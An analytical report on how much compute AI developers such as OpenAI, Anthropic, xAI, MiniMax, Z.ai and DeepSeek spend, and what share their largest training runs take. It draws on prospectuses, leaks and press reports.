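By the end of 2025, OpenAI was less short of chips. It disclosed data center capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 at the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 gigawatts corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, growing faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. The estimate again excludes cloud companies' own use of OpenAI's models, which might add around 25%.

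OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. An even split would put about $8 billion toward research, slightly below the projected $9 billion. The company's accounts suggest somewhat more. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that research and development cost about $19 billion in 2025. In Zitron's leaked accounts, 55% of that, or about $10.5 billion, went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing. Using $10.5 billion instead of $9 billion would lower the two guesses for GPT-5 to about 2% and 5%.

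In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in the company's court case against Elon Musk that OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing that year. Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026) reports from the same testimony that computing cost the company around $30 million in 2017.

The final bill may be higher. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI's longer-term plans have also grown. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030, but a July presentation lists about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the later figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

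### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company said it trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI's forecast was right.

OpenAI may have meant only the number of chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs but declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI mentioned "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but did not say how much compute went to each.

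PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) identifies the chips as Grace Blackwell GPUs in NVL72 systems, citing a post by Nvidia's chief executive. The article's text refers to 100,000 "racks", but the headline's 100,000 GPUs must be correct, because 100,000 racks with 72 GPUs each would have about ten times the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Each GPU has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so the cluster was equal to about 250,000 H100s, four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster.

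OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted, so the table shows three possible lengths, each at 40% utilization, which is typical of pre-training, and at 15%, which is plausible for a run dominated by reinforcement learning. The table uses a price of $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly the price implied by spending $50 billion if OpenAI's fleet quadruples again during 2026.

| Length of run | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 15% | Rental price | Share of $50 billion |
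|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | $0.54 billion | 1.1% |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | $0.81 billion | 1.6% |
| 150 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | $1.35 billion | 2.7% |

The run is larger than GPT-4.5's 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five of the six cases, the exception being a short run at low utilization. Together with OpenAI's own description, this makes it very likely that Epoch AI's forecast came true. You's separate forecast, that nobody would pre-train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, is still unresolved. Astra's cluster could have reached that size in about 116 days at 40% utilization, but only if it did nothing but pre-training.

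Astra's share of the year's compute was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, more than twice the highest figure in the table. If research again accounts for half of the spending in 2026, Astra took 2 to 5% of research compute, compared with 8% for GPT-4.5.

These percentages could be too low. "More than 100,000" GPUs sets no upper limit, and the rollouts may have come partly from other sites. OpenAI also said that other models played a significant role in supervising the training, and the 100,000 GPUs may not include those that ran these models. Brockman said that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment, but he didn't separate training for those purposes, which is part of the run, from testing, which isn't. Still, the omissions would have to be large for the run to account for 8% of $25 billion in research compute. That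 would have taken all 100,000 GPUs for about 222 days, or equivalent computing elsewhere.

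## MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek: accounts of smaller developers

Outsiders know what OpenAI spends on research compute mainly through leaks. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, have published their own figures because both sold shares on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. The exchange requires companies to issue a prospectus with several years of accounts before they list. Both companies listed computing separately within their research and development expenses, which AI developers rarely do.

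Z.ai, also called Zhipu, sells language models mainly to companies and public bodies in China. It listed on January 8, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. MiniMax planned to list a day later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. MiniMax's products include Talkie, a chatbot that plays virtual characters, and the video generator Hailuo.

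Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with $5 billion for OpenAI. They estimate that all final training runs together took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, while the share at OpenAI was about 10% in 2024.

### How the estimate works

The cost of research compute comes from the prospectuses, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs:

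1. They listed the models that each company released during twelve months, with the same one-quarter delay as for OpenAI. For MiniMax, they compared models released in 2025 with spending from October 2024 to September 2025. For Z.ai, both periods were three months earlier.
2. They took each model's number of operations from Epoch AI's database. If a company had disclosed too little, they used a range.
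3. A computer drew random values for utilization, the price per chip-hour and the missing operation counts, then priced all the runs with the usual cost formula. It did this 50,000 times.
4. They divided the results by the company's research compute.

Each draw applies one price and one utilization to all the models, so errors in these inputs don't cancel out. Utilization in pre-training ranges from 15 to 35%, and the price ranges from $1.50 to $3. At 15% utilization and a price of $3, pre-training costs about 2.2 times as much as at the middle values, which would raise Z.ai's share from 12% to about 27%. At 35% and $1.50, the share would be about 6%.

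There is some evidence that the middle price is about right for MiniMax. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a cost of $0.53 million for 258,048 chip-hours of reinforcement learning on the company's M1 model, or about $2.05 per chip-hour.

Utilization in reinforcement learning is less certain. Denain and Wu give conflicting ranges for it, with middle values of about 10% in the text and 3% in the appendix. Reinforcement learning therefore costs about three times as much under the appendix's assumption. If reinforcement learning made up 5% of a model's operations, that assumption would raise the cost of the whole run by about 23%. This wouldn't change the overall conclusion, but the effect would be larger for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

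### MiniMax's share depends on one video model

MiniMax's result depends heavily on Denain and Wu's estimate for one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. They put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

The 12% is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the cost of training but left its experiments in research compute. If Hailuo used a third of research compute, the other models' final runs took about 18% of the rest.

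Denain and Wu defend the $18 million partly on the grounds that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and that companies tend to spend more on training models that matter commercially. This is rather weak support, because Talkie and its Chinese version brought in slightly more than Hailuo, even though a character chatbot probably doesn't need an expensive model of its own.

### Which twelve months the totals cover

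The $141 million for MiniMax doesn't match the period that Denain and Wu describe. The company spent $37.5 million on cloud computing for training in the last quarter of 2024 and $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, which adds up to about $180 million. It spent $141 million in calendar year 2024.

The percentages still seem to be based on the right total. Denain and Wu say that Hailuo 02 made up about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. If research compute was $180 million, final runs cost $41 million and Hailuo 02 accounted for 44% of that. If research compute was $141 million, Hailuo 02's share would be 56%. The most likely explanation is that they calculated with $180 million but printed the figure for 2024.

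Hailuo 02 was probably MiniMax's largest run, since the remaining $23 million or so was split among several other models. At $18 million, it made up 10% of MiniMax's research compute spending. Including the roughly $46 million MiniMax spent on inference over the same twelve months, the run made up about 8% of all compute spending. GPT-4.5 made up 8% of OpenAI's research compute spending and 6% of its total compute spending. But Hailuo 02's cost is so uncertain that its share of research compute could be anywhere from 3% to 28%.

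Z.ai's total of $216 million is more doubtful. A separate Epoch AI table, based on the same prospectus, gives $183 million of research compute for the first half of 2025. That would leave $33 million for the second half of 2024, when Z.ai's research and development expenses were about $186 million. Computing would then have risen from 18% of those expenses to 83% from one half-year to the next. The $216 million may be the total for 2024, as with MiniMax, or the two figures may measure different things.

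If computing also made up 70 to 80% of research and development expenses in late 2024, Z.ai spent well over $300 million on computing over the twelve months. The 12.3% share for the final runs is still correct if Denain and Wu used the right total. If they used $216 million, the final runs cost about $27 million and their share was closer to 8%.

### Hardware missing from Z.ai's bill

Z.ai's figure for research compute covers only fees for computing services from other companies. Z.ai also used equipment that it owned or leased, and the prospectus doesn't separately report how much of that equipment's cost went to research. The estimated cost of final runs covers all their computation, whichever chips performed it, so the share is somewhat too high. In 2024 Z.ai recorded about $38 million of depreciation on all its property and equipment, including offices. Adding all of it to the $216 million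 for research compute would lower the share from 12.3% to 10.5%.

Z.ai's capital spending is a poor guide to how much it spends on training. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that this spending fell from 462 million yuan ($64 million) in 2024 to 75 million yuan ($10 million) in 2025, while research and development expenses rose by 45%. In 2024 the company mostly leased computing equipment and counted the leases as capital spending. In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service, which it didn't count as capital spending. A training run that cost $20 million would have been 31% of capital spending in 2024 and nearly 200% in 2025.

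According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax owns no training clusters, which it calls a "light-asset" strategy. For both MiniMax and Z.ai, it is much better to compare the cost of the largest training run with yearly spending on computing than with capital spending.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu considered whether a company that trails the leaders should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. A leading developer has to test many ideas at scale to find the few that work. A follower can learn about those ideas from publications, rumors and the behavior of the leaders' models. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the follower can concentrate on it. If a follower could skip the experiments, it could match an older OpenAI model for a small fraction of what OpenAI spent.

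Smaller developers do sometimes reproduce a leader's results quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Followers can also train on the outputs of a leader's model. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, which Epoch AI thinks could have supplied 100 billion tokens of text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models.

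MiniMax's 22.6% fits the hypothesis, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. For every dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other research compute and Z.ai about $7, so neither company came close to skipping experiments. Epoch AI concludes that copying doesn't remove the need for experiments, since a follower still has to work out how to make an idea succeed.

The comparison with OpenAI also relies on different assumptions. For OpenAI's smaller models, Epoch AI assumed 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. With those values, MiniMax's share would be about 12% and Z.ai's about 7%. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the Chinese companies probably used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. But the difference is large enough to account for most of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI. Excluding Hailuo would also remove most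 of that gap.

Even with better data, the final run's share of spending might not be a good test of whether a developer saved money by training on a leader's outputs, because doing so makes both the research and the final run cheaper. Suppose a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run, and a follower gets the same result by spending half as much on each. The follower saves $50 million, but its final run still takes 10% of its spending. The total cost of reaching a given level of performance would be more informative, though outsiders would have to separate the cost of one model from the rest of a company's research.

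New prospectuses may add a few data points. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Z.ai plans a second listing in Shanghai and that MiniMax is exploring one. Both companies' budgets have grown since the periods Denain and Wu studied. Z.ai's research and development expenses reached 2.13 billion yuan (about $296 million) in the first half of 2026, up 34% from a year earlier, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

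### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a training cost of its own in December 2024, and many people mistook it for the cost of developing the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this breakdown for a model trained on 2,048 H800s:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
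| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid. According to the report, the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one feature of a model to measure how much it helps. Post-training was cheap partly because DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models to help train V3, and the total also excludes the cost of developing that model.

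The $5.6 million figure is believable for the final run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's size and training data. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes a lower price for computing.

It was a mistake to compare the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run with the whole budgets of American companies. GPT-4.5's final run cost about 70 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 900 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's final run, but it covered an entire research program.

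DeepSeek's report doesn't give its total research compute. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI or MiniMax, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million, but DeepSeek may be quite different from either. The size of its cluster sets a rough upper limit on the run's share. The cluster's 2,048 chips could run for 17.9 million chip-hours in a year, so even if DeepSeek had no other chips, V3 took less than 16% of its computing for the year.

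A single dollar figure can leave out a lot, even when the developer explains what it covers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, cites DeepSeek's figure as an example and instead reports how long training took. For one stage of post-training, the team tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, then spent about half a day on evaluation and related work. Counting only the successful run would leave out three-quarters of the chip-hours used in the four runs.

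The $0.53 million for MiniMax's M1 is even less complete than DeepSeek's figure, because it covers only reinforcement learning. Before that, MiniMax trained an existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. Using the midpoint of Denain and Wu's assumptions, this would have cost about $5.4 million, ten times as much as the reinforcement learning. The original training of the base model would add to that.

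## Anthropic: a developer that rents most of its compute

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in order to sell shares, as MiniMax and Z.ai did. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus required for a share sale in the United States, appeared on October 26. A first amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results.

The prospectus has a "compute and infrastructure" line that covers the whole company. This expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about $5.6 billion of that fell in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. In the third quarter the expense was $9.863 billion,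 more than in the first two quarters combined, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

If the fourth quarter costs the same as the third, Anthropic will spend $28.7 billion on computing in 2026. If costs grow by another 40% in the fourth quarter, the total will be $32.6 billion. The calculations below use $30 billion, or 60% of what OpenAI expected to spend that year.

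### How the first-half bill divides

The prospectus figures that journalists quote don't directly divide the $8.945 billion compute bill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the half-year and $9.7 billion for what he describes as computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't be right as described, because it is larger than the entire compute bill.

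The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries and stock-based pay. The other figures are consistent with this. Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply total expenses of about $17 billion. Subtracting the $2.4 billion and the $9.7 billion leaves $4.9 billion for sales, marketing and administration, which is plausible for a company that gives its cloud partners a share of many sales.

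Anthropic's own figure is for total compute spending, so outsiders have to infer the serving share from another line of the accounts and subtract it to estimate research compute. If all of the $2.4 billion went on chips, serving took 27% of the compute bill and research took the other $6.5 billion, or 73%. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the serving share at "less than a third", which is probably an estimate of the same kind.

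The 73% estimate could be too low or too high. The cost of serving customers may include things other than chips, such as support staff and payment fees, in which case research took more than 73% of the bill. But Anthropic may also record the computing for Claude's free users as a marketing cost. If that came to $1 billion, research compute would fall to $5.5 billion, or 62% of the bill.

The $2.4 billion is also low compared with some outside estimates. It implies that Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after paying to serve its models. R&D World reports that SemiAnalysis put this gross margin at more than 70% in May 2026, and later at more than 85% for one model, Opus 4.8. At a margin of 70%, serving would have cost $4.9 billion, or 55% of the compute bill, and research would have been less than half. The accounts are better evidence than SemiAnalysis' estimate, but the conclusion that most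 compute goes to research depends on what Anthropic includes in the $2.4 billion.

The evidence for 2025 is weaker. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI used that margin to estimate that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference, and calls its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

| | 2025, full year | 2026, first half |
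|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $4.1 billion (60%), press report | $6.5 billion (73%), by subtraction |
| Serving customers | $2.7 billion (40%), estimated from the margin | $2.4 billion (27%), from the accounts |
| All compute | $6.8 billion, sum of the two | $8.945 billion, from the accounts |

The prospectus lends the 2025 column some support. Sacra gives compute expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year, so a full-year total of $6.8 billion would mean about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That is between the average of the three earlier quarters ($1.5 billion) and the first quarter of 2026 ($3.3 billion), as expected if the expense was rising steadily. The serving costs are also consistent. Kahn reports that the $2.4 billion spent on serving in the first half of 2026 was 135% more than a year earlier, which implies $1 billion in the first half of 2025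 and leaves $1.7 billion for the second half.

Anthropic's research share seems to have risen from 60% to 73% while its revenue grew about fourteenfold. By contrast, OpenAI's share fell to about half in 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than its cost of serving customers, so much of the computing it added could go to research.

Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on "training" in 2025 as research compute. Like OpenAI's $3 billion in 2024, that figure is not the cost of the models themselves.

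### Chips that run Claude for Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Some of the compute Anthropic pays for may be unavailable for training because it runs Claude for customers of other companies' cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude this way. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these customers, counts their whole payment as its own revenue, and records the partner's cut as an expense. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, that cut goes under sales and marketing, so it shouldn't be part of the compute bill.

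When Anthropic rents chips directly, it can presumably move them from one use to another. For example, a chip used to serve customers by day could run experiments at night. Forlini describes how Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips across different clouds. But a partner may operate the chips behind its own Claude service, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may then be unable to reassign them to research.

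For 2025, Epoch AI estimated the size of this capacity from the partners' cut:

1. The partners reportedly received $360 million in total, and about half of the gross margin on each sale.
2. If the margin was between 40 and 80%, their cut was 20 to 40% of the sales.
3. Sales through partners were therefore somewhere between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue.
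4. Since serving took 40% of all compute, the partners' services used roughly 10% of it.

The partners' share may have grown since. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article produced with AI assistance, reports that cloud marketplaces handled 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If marketplace customers also accounted for 48% of the serving cost, they used 13% of Anthropic's compute. But 13% could be too high, because a customer may be able to pay through a marketplace and still use Claude on chips that Anthropic rents itself.

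Leaving out this capacity changes the result only slightly. If a training run takes 5% of everything Anthropic pays for, excluding the 13% that partners might control raises the run's share to 5.7%.

It matters a little more in comparisons with OpenAI, whose totals exclude the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Research compute is the safer denominator for comparing the two companies, because neither arrangement affects it.

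### Rent, leases and an $895 billion promise

When a company rents its chips, its rental expense for the year is a good measure of the computing it used, but its accounts also contain much larger numbers that look like budgets.

On November 2, Anthropic disclosed that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Before that, journalists had added up the individual contracts and reached very different totals. *AI* (Parekh 2026) described a draft of the prospectus that surfaced a week before the public version. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gave a round number based on the public version.

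| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases from the main partners, as a minimum. Chip leases raise it to as much as $750 billion |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| $637 billion | The Culled Criterion | Contracts with seven suppliers: $431 billion of minimum spending and rent, and $206 billion of "up to" amounts or payments due on delivery |
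| $750 billion | Parekh | Cloud contracts, more than $160 billion for Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total: purchase commitments and leases, including some it signed after September |

Much of the disagreement comes from chip leases and from contracts that set a ceiling but no fixed amount. An agreement worth "up to" $50 billion might end up costing $10 billion. The totals also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the prospectus.

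These totals are multi-year commitments, not training budgets or annual compute budgets. Sacra reports that $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. After those first twelve months, payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030 and about $30 billion a year from 2031. Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of its contracts for the 2030s, so the later decline doesn't mean that it plans to shrink.

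The commitments pay for both research and serving customers, and the split between them isn't fixed in advance. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If that revenue arrives, much of the capacity will be used to serve customers.

Leases also complicate the accounts. An ordinary cloud contract is a service, so its cost appears as the customer uses it. US accounting rules treat a lease of more than a year on specific equipment more like a purchase, and the customer records the equipment on its own balance sheet at roughly the value of the future payments, excluding interest. Z.ai's capital spending looked so large in 2024 for a similar reason.

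Anthropic will soon have far more leases. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and build and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. The company will still be a tenant, though press accounts call these Anthropic's own data centers. Forlini puts the payments at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year.

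If a training run uses a quarter of that equipment for 100 days, its share of the rent is about $1.7 billion. This is 7% of the year's lease payments but only 1.4% of the value that the leases add to the balance sheet. The percentages differ because the payments cover one year of computing, while the balance sheet value covers five years' worth of equipment.

The first method is the right one for comparing Anthropic's share with OpenAI's. Its denominator is Anthropic's annual compute expense, excluding what the chips' owners spent on them.

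### What the largest run may have cost

The compute bill doesn't reveal the price of any single model. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that training has a "really big" upfront cost, as R&D World reports, but that description would fit almost any amount. The cost can still be bounded, because the quarterly bills limit how much computing a run could have used:

run cost = compute bill while the run lasted × research's share × the run's share of research compute

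The table assumes that the run lasts exactly one quarter and that research takes 73% of the bill throughout. The percentage in each cell is the run's share of the $30 billion that Anthropic may spend on all compute in 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute bill | Run takes a quarter of research compute | Run takes half of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $0.6 billion (2%) | $1.2 billion (4%) |
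| Second | $5.6 billion | $1.0 billion (3%) | $2.0 billion (7%) |
| Third | $9.9 billion | $1.8 billion (6%) | $3.6 billion (12%) |

GPT-4.5's run took nearly a quarter of OpenAI's average research spending while it lasted, so there is a precedent for giving one run a quarter of research compute. Half would be a bold choice for a company that sells several models and has to keep improving all of them. The likely range is therefore about 2 to 6% of the year's compute, or 3 to 8% of research compute. OpenAI's largest run in 2024 took 6% of the year's compute and 8% of research compute. The run's timing matters as much as its size, because Anthropic's compute bill tripled between the first quarter and the third.

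If serving took 55% of compute, as a 70% margin would imply, all the dollar amounts in the table would shrink by almost 40%, but the run's share of research compute would stay the same.

Short-notice rentals inflated Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company attributes its operating loss in that quarter mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. These rentals made up half of the quarter's bill. Anthropic hasn't said how much more it paid, but if the price was double, they provided only about a third of the chip-hours. A large training run needs many chips in one place for months, so a developer would probably plan it on capacity with a long contract. Under the same price assumption,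 the run in the bottom row that takes a quarter of research compute would have cost $1.3 billion on those chips instead of $1.8 billion, or 4.5% of the year's total.

The size of Anthropic's data centers gives a second, independent check. Epoch AI estimates that the company had between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 209,000 a year earlier. The 2025 estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much power Anthropic had, so Epoch AI allows for a large error. The biggest known site is an Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, with about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, whose combined rated speed equals that of 470,000 H100s.

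A 100-day run on that entire campus would use 1.13 billion H100-equivalent hours. Anthropic seems to pay less per hour than OpenAI. Assuming its fleet grew steadily between Epoch AI's two year-end figures, its $6.8 billion bill for 2025 comes to about $1.40 per H100-equivalent hour. At that price the run would cost $1.6 billion, or 5% of the $30 billion. At 40% utilization it would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, more than the largest size calculated above for GPT-6 Astra.

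So a very large run by 2026 standards still fits within the 2 to 6% range. The share could be higher if Anthropic trained across several campuses or generated the run's rollouts on chips elsewhere. The upper limit is 24% of the year's compute spending, or $7.2 billion, which is what a run would have cost if it had used every research chip for the whole third quarter and left none for experiments.

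It is also hard to count the training runs. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Sacra, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they count as one run. The cost of the largest run depends on whether Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 share a base model with those two or with their own predecessors, but Anthropic's total spending does not.

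The same method gives smaller amounts but similar percentages for 2025. If research made up 60% of the bill, a three-month run using 25% of research compute would have cost about $220 million at the average rate of the first nine months and $360 million in the last quarter. Those amounts are 3 to 5% of the $6.8 billion.

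## xAI: a cluster built for training and then partly rented out

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought its own chips and put most of them in one place. For part of 2025 it came close to being a developer with one cluster and one large run. The cluster was Colossus, in Memphis, and the run produced Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and soon afterwards offered shares to the public, so its prospectus shows what the AI business had been spending.

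Colossus has since become two sites. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 300,000 of them at Colossus 1. It estimates that xAI used about 615,000 including its smaller sites, a little over a third of OpenAI's total.

### How large Grok 4's run was

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra has probably overtaken it since, unless Astra's chips averaged only about 15% utilization. Grok 5 is the other model that may have overtaken it. According to SpaceX's May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was then training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Even with the roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025, that site could match Grok 4's run in 78 days at 30% utilization.

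At the same utilization, Grok 4's run would have kept 200,000 H100s, roughly the size of Colossus in the spring of 2025, busy for a little over three months:

200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.4 million seconds ≈ 98 days

That is 27% of those chips' year, or about 468 million chip-hours. But Epoch AI's estimate of the resources behind Grok 4 uses a figure of only 246 million H100-hours. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, the chips would have had to reach 57% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range for large runs. xAI may have done much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Both are based on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

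xAI's statements about reinforcement learning make 57% even less likely. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company used ten times as much compute for this stage of Grok 4 as it had for Grok 3. At the launch, xAI also indicated that Grok 4 had the same amount of pre-training as Grok 3, which was trained on 100,000 H100s. Suppose pre-training lasted 90 days at 40% utilization, and reinforcement learning then took the same number of chip-hours at the 5 to 20% utilization that Epoch AI assumes for it. The whole run would have used 432 million chip-hours and performed 3.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, at an average utilization of 22 to 30%.

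So 30% is a slightly generous assumption for a run of this kind, and a total somewhat over 400 million chip-hours looks more likely than 246 million. The operation count may also be a little high. Reinforcement learning can't have accounted for half of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations unless it ran unusually efficiently. At 10% utilization, that half would have taken 702 million chip-hours, but 200,000 chips could supply only about 680 million in the 142 days between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

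### The run against the site and the year's spending

Epoch AI priced its 246 million chip-hours in two ways, at a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour and at amortized cost plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours, which would have cost roughly $40 million, so the chips account for about $450 million, or $1.83 per chip-hour. That is well above the $1.00 an hour that results from spreading Pilz and colleagues' $35,000 of hardware per chip over a four-year life. At $1.83 an hour, the same hardware would be written off in little more than two years.

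The table uses the four-year life and leaves out electricity, because capital spending doesn't include it.

| | 246 million chip-hours | 468 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price at $2 per hour | $0.49 billion | $0.94 billion |
| Purchase cost charged to the run | $0.25 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Share of the hardware cost of Colossus with 200,000 chips ($7 billion) | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Share of 2024 capital spending on Colossus ($6 billion) | 4.1% | 7.8% |
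| Share of 2025 capital spending on AI ($12.7 billion) | 1.9% | 3.7% |

The last denominator comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which reports the AI business as a separate segment. The figures cover all of 2025, although SpaceX took over xAI later. The segment includes the social network X, but chips and data centers presumably made up most of its capital spending. With Epoch AI's faster write-off, the shares in the bottom row would be 3.5% and 6.7%.

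Neither year's spending corresponds exactly to the run, because xAI bought many of Grok 4's chips in 2024 and put much of its 2025 money into Colossus 2, which contributed little or nothing to Grok 4. The run equals 4–8% of 2024 purchases but only 2–4% of 2025 purchases because xAI doubled its spending.

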